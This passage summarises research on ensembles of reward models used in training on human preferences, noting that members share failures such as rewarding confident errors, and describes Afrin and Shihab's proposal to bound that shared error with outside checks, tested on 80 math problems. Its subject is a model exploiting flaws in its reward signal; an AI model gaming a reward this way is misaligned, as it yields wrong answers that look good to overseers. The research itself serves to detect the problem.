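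Afrin and Shihab report a 2023 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when their members differ before training on human preferences begins, though all members still share some failures. Coste and colleagues' ensemble members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their random seeds. The model that later judged the responses also provided the training labels, apart from random mistakes. If human annotators consistently preferred confident errors, every member would learn that preference, and this kind of experiment couldn't detect the problem.

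Detecting an error that the ensemble's members share requires outside evidence, such as answers that someone can verify. Afrin and Shihab propose using two independent outside checks to estimate the shared error and set an upper limit on how much quality a search could lose. In a test on 80 math problems, the limit was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.
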